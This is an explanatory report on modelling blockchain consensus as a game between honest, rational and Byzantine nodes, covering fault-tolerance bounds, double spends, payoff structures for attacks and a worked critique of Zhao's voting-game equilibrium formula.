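# Modelling blockchain consensus as a game between honest and attacking nodes, and working out when an attack pays

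## What consensus protocols assume about their nodes, and what a game adds

A blockchain is an ordered list of transactions, divided into blocks. Many computers, called nodes, run the blockchain and each keep a copy of the list. No single owner decides what goes on it, so the nodes follow a consensus protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages that should leave them all with the same list. Computer scientists usually judge such a protocol by how many nodes can break the rules before the copies diverge. The people who run nodes earn money by following the rules but might earn more by breaking them, and a game-theoretic model is a way of working out when breaking them pays more.

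### What the nodes record, and why the copies must agree

A payment on a blockchain is a message with a sender, a receiver and an amount, which the sender signs with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and nobody without the key can forge it. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, imagines people recording signed payments in a shared public spreadsheet. The signatures would stop Bob from spending Alice's money, but Alice could enter a payment of money she does not have, pay the same money to two people at about the same time, or delete old entries. A bank prevents all this by keeping the list itself, but the designers of a blockchain have to prevent it without a bank.

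Much of the difficulty is in agreeing on the order of payments. If Alice signs two payments from the same coins, one to Bob and one to Carol, each is valid on its own. The payment listed first counts, and the other fails for lack of funds. Two nodes that list them in opposite orders will therefore disagree about who owns the coins.

Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Foundations of Blockchains* (2021), set two requirements for a consensus protocol. Safety, which Roughgarden calls consistency, means that no two nodes ever disagree about the order of two transactions, although a slow node may lag behind the rest. For a user, this means that confirmed transactions stay confirmed. Liveness means that every valid transaction submitted eventually reaches every node's list. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, if every node kept an empty list forever, the system would satisfy safety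 but not liveness.

### How many faulty nodes a protocol can tolerate

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is the classic statement of the problem. It describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. The term "Byzantine node" comes from this story and means a node that may do anything, even harm the system at a loss to itself.

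With three generals, one traitor is enough to make this impossible. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which because the messages are the same in both cases. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. Lieutenant 1 must therefore attack in the other case too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat after hearing "retreat" from the commander. So a treacherous commander can send two loyal lieutenants in opposite directions. Lamport and colleagues extended the result by letting each of the three generals stand in for a third of a larger army. They showed that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

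This argument depends on a traitor being able to misreport what somebody else said. Signatures prevent this, and Lamport and colleagues' protocol for signed messages can handle any number of traitors. Blockchain nodes do sign their messages, so the one-third limit on modern voting protocols must come from unpredictable delay instead. Roughgarden gives the intuition in two steps. Suppose there are n nodes, of which up to f are Byzantine.

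An honest node (one that follows the protocol whatever its payoff) can wait for at most n − f replies before acting, because the f Byzantine nodes may never answer. But the f nodes that have not answered may be honest ones with slow connections, in which case f of the replies received are from Byzantine nodes. The honest replies must still outnumber these, so f must be less than half of n − f, which means f < n/3. With 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, an honest node waits for 67 replies, and at least 34 are honest. With 34 Byzantine nodes, it waits for 66 replies, and as few as 32 may be honest.

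The bound therefore depends on assumptions about the network as well as on the protocol. If every message arrives within a known time and all nodes know each other's public keys in advance, some protocols still work when 99% of the nodes are Byzantine. Roughgarden considers the timing assumption unreasonable at the scale of the Internet, where long outages happen.

Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that introduced the system, argues that Bitcoin is secure as long as honest nodes control more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers. This raises the tolerable share of attackers from a third to just under a half, but the protocol must again assume that messages arrive reasonably promptly. Anyone can join or leave without registering, and the honest nodes need no list of who is taking part. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) calls this the fully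 permissionless setting and contrasts it with that of protocols such as Algorand's, which work from a list of current participants and need the honest ones on it to be active.

In an open system, one person can set up any number of identities, so the system cannot give each identity one vote. It has to weight votes by something scarce, in practice either computing power or coins. When votes are weighted by coins, "one third of the nodes" means one third of the coins on deposit, whoever owns them.

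### Three ways of accepting a block

In a voting committee, the nodes with a vote (validators) accept a block once it has a quorum, the required number or weight of votes. Cosmos' *Byzantine Consensus Algorithm*, the documentation of a widely used protocol, describes three steps. One validator proposes a block, the validators broadcast a first vote on it (the prevote), and those who see prevotes for the block from more than two thirds of the voting power broadcast a second (the precommit). The block becomes final when precommits for it also exceed two thirds of the voting power. This threshold prevents conflicting blocks from becoming final in the same round because any two quorums overlap. With 100 equal validators, any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members. If no more than 33 validators are Byzantine, at least one of the shared members is honest, and an honest validator does not vote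 for two conflicting blocks in the same round. Decentralized Thoughts (2022), a research blog, gives the general form: if at most f of n nodes are Byzantine, and f is less than a third of n, any two quorums of n − f share at least f + 1 nodes. To prevent conflicts between rounds, a validator that has precommitted to a block stays locked on it until it sees a newer quorum of prevotes for something else. Because the threshold is so high, any group with a third of the votes can halt the chain by not voting.

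Under proof of work, nodes don't vote explicitly. A node, here called a miner, gathers pending transactions into a block, adds the hash of the previous block (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and an arbitrary string, and computes the hash of the whole. It tries different strings until the hash begins with enough zeros. Budish gives the example of a Bitcoin block from January 2024 whose hash has 19 leading zeros, a result expected about once in 75 billion trillion tries. Finding such a string takes an enormous number of computations, but checking it takes only one. The software resets the difficulty roughly every two weeks so that blocks arrive ten minutes apart on average. Other miners check the new block and accept it by building the next one on top. If two blocks have the same predecessor, the chain forks, and miners follow Nakamoto's longest-chain rule by extending the chain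 with the most work in it. The winning miner receives new coins, 3.125 bitcoins per block since April 2024, plus the transaction fees.

Under proof of stake, a validator's weight is a deposit in the blockchain's own currency. Ethereum, the largest such system, switched from proof of work in September 2022. According to eth2book's *Technical Overview*, a validator starts with a stake of 32 ether, and time runs in slots of 12 seconds, with 32 slots to an epoch. One validator proposes a block in each slot, and every validator votes once per epoch. The votes pick the newest block to build on, which keeps the chain moving, and make checkpoints final once two thirds of the stake supports them. After that, nodes ignore any branch that conflicts with a final checkpoint. Validators who sign two conflicting blocks or votes (equivocation) lose some of their deposit, a penalty known as slashing. One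 operator can run thousands of Ethereum validators from a single machine, so there are far fewer independent decision makers than validators. Other proof-of-stake systems keep the longest-chain rule and draw each proposer at random, so a holder of 10% of the stake, in Roughgarden's example, has a one in ten chance of proposing the next block.

### A double spend, step by step

Voting protocols and longest-chain protocols tend to fail in different ways. When the network breaks down, a voting committee usually stalls, whereas a longest-chain system carries on and may later drop blocks that users thought were settled. An attacker can exploit the second kind of failure to double spend, that is, to reverse a confirmed payment after receiving what it paid for. Roughgarden uses the purchase of a car. On a proof-of-work chain it would go like this:

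1. The attacker signs a payment to the dealer and broadcasts it. Miners put it in a block.
2. In secret, the attacker starts mining another branch from the block just before that one. It contains a payment of the same coins back to the attacker.
3. The dealer waits until several more blocks have followed the payment, regards it as confirmed, and hands over the car.
4. Once the secret branch is longer than the public one, the attacker publishes it.
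5. The other miners follow the longest-chain rule and switch. The payment to the dealer now conflicts with an earlier entry on the list, so it is void. The attacker has both the car and the coins.

The attacker still cannot forge signatures or create coins from nothing, and can only take back money they recently spent.

Whether step 4 succeeds depends on the attacker's share of the computing power, a. If a is below one half, an attacker who is z blocks behind eventually catches up with probability (a/(1 − a))^z. If a is one half or more, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually, however long the dealer waits. Nakamoto also allowed for the blocks that the attacker mines in secret while the dealer waits. If the dealer waits for five further blocks, an attacker with 10% of the computing power succeeds about 0.09% of the time, and one with 30% succeeds about 17.7% of the time. To push the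 risk below 0.1%, the dealer has to wait for 24 blocks against an attacker with 30% of the power and 340 blocks against one with 45%.

In a voting committee, the same fraud requires two conflicting blocks, each with its own quorum. Because any two quorums overlap, such a fork implies that some members broke the protocol. Cosmos shows that members with at least a third of the voting power must have either signed conflicting votes or cast votes they cannot justify, and their signatures remain as evidence.

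### What a game adds

All of these bounds classify nodes as honest or Byzantine without giving either kind a motive. Game theory adds motives through payoffs. A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) studies noncooperative games, in which each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others.

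Suppose two nodes, A and B, can reverse a payment only if both attack. In this example, with invented payoffs, a node that follows the protocol earns 1, and a node that attacks alone fails and loses 1. If both attack, each earns 3. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B follows | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A follows | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| A attacks | −1, 1 | 3, 3 |

A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against what the others are doing. If B follows, A's best response is to follow, which gives a payoff of 1 instead of −1. If B attacks, A's best response is to attack, which gives 3 instead of 1. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing its strategy alone. This game has two equilibria without randomising, one where both nodes follow and one where both attack. In a third, each node attacks with probability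 one half. A node does better by attacking if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack, and by following if it thinks the chance is lower.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but there can be several, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. For mining, Budish cites a proof by Biais and colleagues that honest mining on the longest chain is a Nash equilibrium, though other equilibria can also exist. The proof assumes that every miner is small, which rules out a majority attack.

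In the table, "both follow" is an equilibrium because neither node gains by attacking alone, even though both would be better off attacking together. This kind of equilibrium doesn't stop two nodes that can communicate from agreeing to attack.

If the payoff from a joint attack drops from 3 to 0.5, following is the better choice whatever the other node does, and "both follow" is the only equilibrium left. The fault bound is the same in both versions, since one attacker fails and two succeed, but a second node no longer has a reason to join an attack.

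Fault bounds were first meant for systems such as a company's database kept on several of its own servers, an example that Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) give in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*. The company needs to know how many servers it takes to survive k failures (2k + 1 and 3k + 1 are common answers) and how likely it is that more than k fail at once. It can calculate that likelihood from a model of how servers fail. An open blockchain raises similar questions. For many settings, researchers have established the largest share of computing power or stake that an attacker can hold without breaking the protocol. How likely somebody is to acquire more than that share and use it is a different sort of question, because the attacker decides whether to do so. Budish and colleagues argue that this question makes no sense without an economic model of what the attack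 would cost.

The Bitcoin paper briefly considers an attacker's incentives. Nakamoto argues that a "greedy attacker" with more computing power than all the honest nodes ought to find it more profitable to mine new coins than to undermine the value of coins already in hand, but gives no calculation. Budish argues that Nakamoto should have treated security as a condition on what an attacker stands to gain, rather than following the literature of the 1980s in treating it as a property that holds up to some share of bad nodes. Under the older definition, two proof-of-work chains with identical rules have the same bound of one half, even if half of the computing power costs a few thousand dollars an hour on one and many millions on the other.

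## Writing down the players, their choices and their payoffs

The two-node game above had invented payoffs and only two moves. To model a real blockchain, a modeller has to say who the players are, list what they can do, including the harmful moves, and put a value on each outcome. Some of these decisions can determine whether an attack appears to pay before anyone has solved for an equilibrium.

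### Who plays

Most current models build on one that predates Bitcoin. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) wanted groups such as 500 students in a dormitory to back up each other's files. Nobody controlled all the machines, and each student had a reason to use the service while contributing as little disk space as possible. They therefore sorted nodes into three types, whose initials give the BAR model its name. Byzantine nodes may do anything, as before, and altruistic nodes are the same as honest nodes. Rational nodes deviate from the protocol if and only if this raises their net benefit, so they follow it when both choices benefit them equally.

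The Byzantine type includes malicious nodes, broken or misconfigured machines, and nodes that pursue some goal the modeller doesn't know about. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational nodes act alone, and count any that collude as Byzantine. This keeps the game simple, but it is an odd way to classify two operators who agree to split the proceeds of a theft, since they are plainly acting for profit.

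Zhao (2020), in *Permissioned Blockchain Revisited*, studies blockchains that admit only approved members and divides the nodes into citizens, terrorists and adventurers. Citizens always vote for the proposed block, terrorists always vote against it, and adventurers vote whichever way pays more. These types resemble those in BAR, but terrorists are much weaker than Byzantine nodes, which can sign two conflicting blocks. A terrorist can at most help to stop a good block.

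Other models have no honest validators. *Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2019) treats every committee member as either rational or Byzantine, and the Byzantine members try to reduce the rational members' payoffs whatever the effect on their own. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo, 2026) uses a committee of 3f + 1 validators, of which f are Byzantine and the other 2f + 1 are rational and free to collude or take bribes. Assuming no honest validators is a demanding test of a protocol, because it can't rely on any validator to follow the rules unless doing so pays.

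It may be too demanding unless some other participants are honest. In *CoBRA*, Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues (2025) consider users who accept a payment on validators' signatures alone, without checking with anyone else. They prove that no quorum-based protocol can be secure for such users once rational and Byzantine validators together exceed two thirds of the total. *CoBRA* therefore assumes that at least a third of the validators are honest. In the 2026 model, users instead pass on the signatures they receive and wait before accepting a payment. The model also assumes one honest computer outside the committee, which stores and forwards signatures but has no vote.

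Attackers can also be modelled as rational. In *Committee-based Blockchains as Games Between Opportunistic players and Adversaries*, Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2021) let both opportunistic players and adversaries play best responses, so the two types differ in what they want.

Players usually know their own type but not the others'. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues (2019) explain that if everyone could recognise Byzantine nodes in advance, the system could exclude them. In *STAKE*, Naderi and Gramoli (2026) assume that Byzantine players know everyone's type, and so know which nodes might accept a bribe, while the other players remain uncertain.

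The number of nodes of each type is just as hard to observe. In Aiyer and colleagues' model, rational nodes assume that the maximum number of Byzantine nodes are present and act to hurt them as much as possible. In *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024) criticise designs that prescribe different behaviour for different numbers of Byzantine and rational nodes, because these require exact knowledge of both numbers. They look for equilibria that still hold when the numbers change.

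A modeller also has to decide whether a player is a machine or the person who runs it. *A Survey on Applications of Game Theory in Blockchain* (Liu, Luong and colleagues, 2019) lists miners, mining pools and users as possible players. The operator is usually the better choice, because they make the decisions, collect the rewards and, as Aiyer and colleagues note, bear any fine. *CoBRA*, by Avarikioti and colleagues, allows somebody who deposits several times the standard stake to control that many validators, and Naderi and Gramoli assume that nobody can detect when several accounts have the same owner.

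Suppose a committee has 100 equal validators and a quorum of 67, and one operator runs 34 of them. If we model the validators as 100 independent players, we test what happens when one of them stops voting. The remaining 99 can still pass blocks, so no validator appears to matter. But the operator can switch off all 34 at once, which leaves 66 votes and halts the chain.

### What a node can do

In the simplest models, a node votes yes or no. Zhao counts abstention as a no because voting protocols treat a missing vote that way. This is correct for deciding whether a block passes, but abstaining and voting no can have different payoffs if the system rewards no votes on bad blocks. In the 2019 model by Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues, nodes decide separately whether to propose a valid block, whether to check another node's block, and whether to vote for it.

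Attacks need further moves:

- **Equivocating.** A validator signs two conflicting blocks or votes, which leaves proof of the offence.
- **Withholding.** A node keeps back a vote, a block or a set of signatures that it should have sent. Aiyer and colleagues point out how hard this is to punish. The receiver complains that nothing arrived, the sender insists otherwise, and a third party can't tell who is right.
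- **Censoring.** The nodes leave chosen transactions out of a block. In the 2026 model by Avarikioti and colleagues, the signers of a block share its fees, so each of them loses money on every omitted transaction that carried a fee. No rational signer censors such a transaction unless somebody pays for it.
- **Leaving, or never joining.** Zhang (2026), in *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment*, adds a halfway option. A user may stay out, register and do nothing more, or register and reserve the computing capacity to do the work if selected.

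Players can also betray the attackers. In Naderi and Gramoli's game, Byzantine players choose whether to attack and whether to offer bribes, and rational players choose whether to collude with them or betray them. A player who betrays them pretends to join the attack, collects the attackers' contradictory signatures and hands them over as evidence in return for a reward.

An attacker's possible moves should include the one that earns the attack payoff. In Zhao's model, dissenters can only vote no. A large enough group of them could halt a voting committee but couldn't steal anything, yet Zhao illustrates their payoff with a 2016 theft of $72 million.

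### What each outcome pays

Let r be a node's reward for following the protocol, G its gain from a successful attack, C the cost of attacking, and S the penalty if the attack fails. All four are amounts per player.

When a block passes, the reward **r** can go to all committee members or only to those who voted for it. *Rational Behaviors in Committee-Based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) compares the two rules when sending a vote has a small cost. If all members are paid, a node whose vote isn't needed can save that cost by staying silent, but if only voters are paid, it votes to collect the reward. When a block that needs more than one vote passes, exactly the required number of nodes vote under the first rule, while all of them vote under the second, which wastes messages. Both rules also have an equilibrium in which nobody votes.

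Paying all members has another drawback. The survey *Consensus in the Age of Blockchains* (2017) reports an argument from the designers of Solidus, an early protocol with rational nodes, that members on equal pay may block changes to the committee to stay on and keep getting paid. Solidus gives extra pay to the members who approve a change fastest.

Paying only the proposer of the block is also risky, because the other signers would lose nothing if the block failed. Avarikioti and colleagues note that an attacker could then stall a block by bribing a single signer with any positive amount, so their 2026 design splits the fees equally among all the signers.

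Zhang separates pay for being registered from pay for verified work, and both are due only if the committee's task succeeds. Registration pay motivates a member to work only to the extent that the task might fail without them. Suppose the task needs two working members, and the protocol selects each member who has reserved capacity with probability one half. A selected member is pivotal if exactly one of the others is selected. With five others, the chance is 5/32, or about 16%. With 20 others, it is about 0.002%. If the pool grows while the number of workers needed stays the same, pay for verified work soon becomes the only payment that motivates members to work.

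The **attack gain, G**, from a double spend is limited by how much the attacker can spend. Naderi and Gramoli therefore split each player's assets into stake, which is locked up, and liquid coins. A player who spends the same liquid coins on two conflicting branches gains up to their full value, and spending them on four branches gains up to three times their value. *SNARE* (2026) similarly adds the amount stolen through a multiple spend to a rational player's payoff.

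In the 2026 model by Avarikioti and colleagues, a rational validator's payoff is its protocol rewards, any bribes and its share of the double-spent value, minus any slashed stake. They warn that the gain has no natural upper limit on a chain that keeps running, because attackers may be able to double spend repeatedly. An estimate of G from a single payment can therefore be much too low.

**The cost, C.** *CoBRA* (Avarikioti et al.) treats the cost of running a validator as negligible, on the grounds that rewards exceed it and operators accounted for it before joining. This is reasonable when the choice is between following the protocol and attacking. The operator pays for the server either way, so C needs to include only the extra cost of attacking, such as rented computing power. When the choice is between staying and leaving, the running cost can't be ignored, because leaving saves all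 of it.

**Penalties and other losses.** S is usually slashed stake, though it could include a fine or the loss of future rewards. An attack may also lower the price of the coins that a node holds. This loss, written L, differs from S because it affects both attackers and bystanders. Under proof of work, an attacker's equipment may also lose value.

### Paying for votes on a chain without a coin

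Firms and public bodies use permissioned chains for records such as certificates and property rights, and these chains often have no coin to pay validators. In *Incentive Compatibility In Consensus Protocols And DAOs*, Murano, Bruno and Vespri consider rewarding validators with a reputation score, w, and compare two schemes. Scheme A rewards only yes votes on blocks that pass, while Scheme B rewards any vote that matches the outcome.

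| Scheme and vote | Block accepted | Block rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A, yes | w | 0 |
| A, no | 0 | 0 |
| B, yes | w | 0 |
| B, no | 0 | w |

Validators in this model also care about the outcome. The validators Murano and colleagues call "honest" get satisfaction when a true block passes or a false one fails, and the "faulty" ones get it when a true block fails or a false one passes. Both groups respond to payoffs, so both are rational in this report's terms. The table leaves out this satisfaction because a validator who cannot change the outcome gets the same amount from either vote.

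Under scheme A, a yes vote is never worse than a no vote, and it is better whenever the block passes. A validator who wants a false block to fail still has a reason to approve it, so Murano and colleagues reject the scheme. They conclude that under scheme B, the dominant strategy for these validators (the one that is best whatever the others do) is to accept true blocks and reject false ones.

This conclusion is too strong. If p is the probability that a false block will fail, a no vote earns pw on average and a yes vote earns (1 − p)w, so voting no is better only if p is above one half. Scheme B rewards voting with the winning side, even when that side is wrong. It still improves on scheme A, because a validator who expects a false block to fail now loses the reward by approving it.

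Murano and colleagues miss this because they use vote counts as probabilities. They give the probability that a false block fails as 2n/3 + 1, where n is the number of validators. For 100 validators this comes to almost 68, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

### When attacking pays a single node

Suppose that others may attempt an attack and that it will succeed with probability q whether or not a particular node joins in. If the attack succeeds, a node that followed the protocol earns nothing, for example because its block drops off the chain. The node then faces these payoffs:

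| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Node attacks | G − C | −S − C |
| Node follows | 0 | r |

Attacking has an expected payoff of qG − (1 − q)S − C, and following has an expected payoff of (1 − q)r. Attacking therefore pays when

qG − (1 − q)S − C > (1 − q)r.

Moving every term with q to the left gives q(G + r + S) > r + S + C. The break-even probability is

q* = (r + S + C) / (G + r + S).

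Suppose, for illustration, that r = 1, G = 10 and C = 0. Without a penalty, q* is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the node joins an attack that it expects to fail ten times out of eleven. With a penalty of 32, the number of ether in a standard Ethereum stake, q* rises to 33/43, or about 0.77. If attacking costs 5 instead of 0, the thresholds rise to about 0.55 without the penalty and 0.88 with it.

Once the cost C reaches G, q* is at least 1 and the attack never pays. As long as C is less than G, raising the penalty S pushes q* towards 1 but never all the way, because a penalty that applies only after failure can't deter a node that is sure the attack will succeed. Even with a penalty of 1,000 and no cost, q* is 0.99.

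The break-even probability is much higher if the penalty also applies after a successful attack. In the 2026 model by Avarikioti and colleagues, a validator that equivocates loses its stake whether or not the attack succeeds. The condition for attacking becomes qG − S − C > (1 − q)r, and the break-even probability becomes (r + S + C)/(G + r). With a penalty of 32 and no cost, that is 33/11 = 3, which is above 1, so this attack would never pay. A modeller should therefore check whether a successful attacker could escape slashing before relying on the figure of 0.77.

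### Why a fall in the coin's price may not deter an attack

In this model, the fall in value of a node's own coins after a successful attack does not deter it from attacking, although people often argue that it would. Suppose a node holds coins that would lose L in value if the attack succeeded. The expected loss is qL whether the node attacks or follows, so the two terms cancel and q* stays the same. For example, let L = 100, q = 0.5 and S = 0, with the other values as before. Attacking gives 5 − 50 = −45 and following gives 0.5 − 50 = −49.5, so attacking is better by 4.5.

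The same cancellation occurs in the 2019 model by Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues when the number of Byzantine nodes, f, is large enough to pass an invalid block without help. A voter earns a reward R, and each rational node loses κ if an invalid block passes. The proposer is Byzantine with probability f/n, so a rational node that votes without checking the block expects R − (f/n)κ, minus the cost of sending. If it stays silent, it expects −(f/n)κ. It therefore votes whenever R exceeds the cost of sending, however large κ is.

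The terms cancel only if the node holds the same coins in both cases and G already accounts for the lower price. If the attacker is paid in the attacked coin, a crash in its price reduces the gain from attacking.

The loss no longer cancels for a node that might be pivotal. Let the attack succeed with probability q₁ if the node joins and q₀ if it doesn't. Attacking now pays when

q₁G − (1 − q₁)S − C − (q₁ − q₀)L > (1 − q₀)r.

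The node counts the loss only in proportion to q₁ − q₀, the amount by which joining raises the attack's chance of success. If that amount is one percentage point, a loss of 100 counts as 1.

At the other extreme, the attack cannot succeed without the node, so q₀ = 0. With r = 1, G = 10 and no cost or penalty, the break-even value of q₁ is 0.1 if L = 0 and 0.2 if L = 5. Once L reaches 9, attacking never pays, whereas even a loss of 100 did not change the non-pivotal node's choice in the example above.

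This is another reason to treat the operator as the player. An operator with 34 validators is far more likely to be pivotal than any one of the machines, and probably holds more coins. If a model treats the machines as separate players, the fall in price can cancel out of each machine's payoff comparison, even though it would matter a great deal to the person who controls them all.

### Errors that change the answer

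Leaving out a cost is harmless only if the player pays it under every option. Zhao states that the model ignores the costs of mining and of attacking, including electricity and hardware. An attack can then look profitable only because its cost is missing from the model. In the example without a penalty, ignoring a cost of 5 lowers the break-even probability from 0.55 to 0.09.

Totals and amounts per node are also easy to mix up. If ten attackers share loot of 100, G is 10. Entering 100 instead lowers the break-even probability from 0.09 to 0.01 without a penalty, and from 0.77 to 0.25 with a penalty of 32.

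Zhao makes a mistake of this kind. The payoff functions divide one sum among the nodes that vote for the block and another among the adventurers who vote against it, so both sums are group totals. The next equation requires the payoffs of all non-Byzantine nodes to add up to zero, but it multiplies each sum by the number of nodes in its group, as if every node had received the whole amount. If the equation used totals throughout, it would make the two sums equal, which contradicts Zhao's remark that the attackers' sum is far larger. It would also no longer include the group sizes, which Zhao's equilibrium depends on.

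Finally, unlike r and S, q depends on how many others attack, and so does G when the attackers share the gains. Suppose an attack needs 34 attackers and yields 340 in total. With exactly 34, each gets 10. If 68 join, success is more likely but each gets only 5, and the break-even probability rises from 0.09 to 0.17 without a penalty, or from 0.77 to 0.87 with a penalty of 32. A node that expects nobody else to attack should set q to zero and follow the protocol. A modeller who sets q to 0.5 is making an assumption about what the other nodes will do, which the model should be used to work out.

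## Solving the voting game and checking the solution

To work out how many nodes will join an attack, a modeller has to find the game's Nash equilibria. *The Blockchain Game* (Zhao, 2019) gives a formula for this when nodes vote by simple majority, and the 2020 paper on permissioned blockchains adapts it to a two-thirds quorum. However, the outcome the formula gives is not an equilibrium. The game usually has two equilibria in which nodes don't randomise. In one, every rational node follows the protocol, and in the other, every rational node attacks.

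### Zhao's formula

In Zhao's committee, c honest nodes always vote yes and t Byzantine nodes always vote no. Of the rational nodes, g vote yes and b vote no. The formula is meant to predict g and b.

If yes votes outnumber no votes, the yes voters share a pot of money Y, so each receives Y/(g + c), and the no voters receive nothing. Otherwise the rational no voters share a pot N, so each receives N/b, and the yes voters receive nothing. In Zhao's numerical example, Y is $100,000, roughly what a miner earned for a Bitcoin block at the time, and N is $70 million. The ratio ρ = Y/N (γ in the paper) is 1/700.

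Zhao adds two conditions. The payoffs of all non-Byzantine nodes must sum to zero, which the paper writes as

(c + g)Y − bN = 0, so b = ρ(c + g).

The yes voters must also have a two-thirds quorum:

c + g ≥ 1 + 2(t + b).

Substituting the first condition into the second gives c + g ≥ (1 + 2t)/(1 − 2ρ). Zhao then takes the smallest values that satisfy it:

g* = (1 + 2t)/(1 − 2ρ) − c

b* = ρ(1 + 2t)/(1 − 2ρ)

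With 1,000 Byzantine and 500 honest nodes, for example, about 1,507 rational nodes vote yes and about 3 vote no.

Zhao applies the formula to a blockchain of 10,000 nodes and varies the proportions of honest and Byzantine nodes. The number of rational nodes voting no hardly changes, while rational nodes voting yes replace any missing honest nodes. Zhao concludes that a system with enough rational nodes will reach equilibrium even with no honest nodes.

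Both patterns follow directly from the algebra, so the simulation doesn't show nodes adjusting to one another. The sum c + g* does not depend on c, so removing an honest node from the formula always adds a rational yes voter. With ρ at 1/700, b* equals (1 + 2t)/698, which stays below 29 even if t is 10,000.

### Why the formula does not give an equilibrium

Zhao's quorum condition guarantees that the yes side wins, so in the example above the three or so rational no voters earn nothing. If one of them switched to yes, it would collect a share of Y, about $50. A rational no voter gains by switching whenever b* is above zero, so the split is not a Nash equilibrium.

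Zhao's proof is wrong in both cases. In the first, Zhao argues that a no voter would not switch because Y is smaller than N, but this compares the two pots instead of what the node would receive. Nobody receives any of N unless the attack succeeds. In the second, Zhao argues that if a yes voter switched to no, the quorum would break and some other no voter would switch to yes to restore it. A Nash equilibrium holds everyone else's choice fixed, so the proof can't rely on another node's reaction. That reaction also contradicts the first case, in which a no voter never wants to switch.

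In the 2019 paper, Zhao argues more briefly that the solution to the equations is "obviously" an equilibrium because a finite game must have at least one. But Nash's theorem doesn't show whether a particular candidate is an equilibrium.

Most of the problems come from the zero-sum condition. As the previous section explained, it mixes up group totals and amounts per node, but even with that corrected, it would not follow from the payoffs. Only one of the two pots is ever paid out, so the non-Byzantine nodes together receive either Y or N, never zero. The formula always includes some rational no voters because of this condition.

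Some simple arithmetic turns up further problems in Zhao's 2020 version:

- **The groups need not add up to the number of nodes.** With t = 1,000 they sum to about 3,010, whatever c is, so nearly 7,000 of the 10,000 nodes are missing. The total comes to 10,000 only if t is about 3,323. With t = 1,000 and c = 5,000, the formula predicts −2,993 rational yes voters.
- **The payoffs and the quorum use different thresholds.** If 60 of 100 nodes vote yes, the payoffs reward them for a block that has not reached the two-thirds quorum.
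- **The voting probability does not match the formula.** Zhao defines the probability that a rational node votes yes as g*/(g* + b*). With t = 1,000 and c = 500 this ratio is 0.998, but the expression printed in the paper gives 0.498. Neither is an equilibrium strategy for a node that expects the yes side to win, because such a node should vote yes every time.

### Solving the game again

The game is easy to repair by dropping the zero-sum condition and fixing the number of rational nodes at a, so that g + b = a. Zhao's payoffs and simple majority stay the same.

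Suppose every rational node votes yes. If one switches to no, the yes side has c + a − 1 votes and the no side has t + 1. The switch defeats the block only if c + a − 1 is at most t + 1. So if c + a exceeds t + 2, a lone attacker fails and earns nothing, and "all follow" is an equilibrium.

Suppose every rational node votes no. If one switches to yes, the yes side has c + 1 votes and the no side t + a − 1. If t + a is at least c + 2, the attack still succeeds, and the node that switched loses its share of N and gets nothing in return. "All attack" is then an equilibrium too, whatever the sizes of the pots. If t + a equals c or c + 1, a single defector could make the attack fail, but with Zhao's pots it would earn far less than by staying with the attack.

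This example has 100 nodes, with c = 20, t = 10 and a = 70. Both conditions hold easily, since 90 exceeds 12 and 80 exceeds 22. The table uses Zhao's pots of $100,000 and $70 million to show what happens as more rational nodes attack.

| Rational nodes attacking | Yes votes | No votes | Each yes voter gets | Each rational no voter gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | $1,111 | – |
| 1 | 89 | 11 | $1,124 | $0 |
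| 39 | 51 | 49 | $1,961 | $0 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | $0 | $1,750,000 |
| 69 | 21 | 79 | $0 | $1,014,493 |
| 70 | 20 | 80 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

No split between the two extremes is an equilibrium. With 1 to 39 attackers the block passes, and each attacker would do better by voting yes. With 40 to 69 the attack succeeds, and each rational node still voting yes would do better by joining it. The original 40 attackers would like to keep the others out, because newcomers dilute their shares, but they cannot. At exactly 39 attackers, an attacker gains by switching to yes, but a yes voter gains even more by becoming the fortieth attacker, so either extreme could result.

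In another equilibrium, every rational node randomises, as in the two-node game at the start. Each attacks with probability about 0.37, and the attack succeeds about six times in 10,000. This equilibrium is fragile, because a node that expects the others to attack slightly more or less often should stop randomising.

A two-thirds quorum leaves the two main equilibria in place. If a block needs 67 yes votes, the number of rational nodes required to stop it falls from 40 to 24. The example keeps Zhao's payoffs to show how the game works, although nodes cannot steal anything just by voting no.

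For comparison, Zhao's formula with c = 20 and t = 10 gives about one rational yes voter and 0.03 rational no voters. The other 69 rational nodes do not appear in it.

### What "honesty is an equilibrium" leaves open

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium shows that a rational node will follow the protocol if it expects the others to, but not that it should expect this. In the 70-node game, all attacking is also an equilibrium, and it gives each rational node 900 times the payoff.

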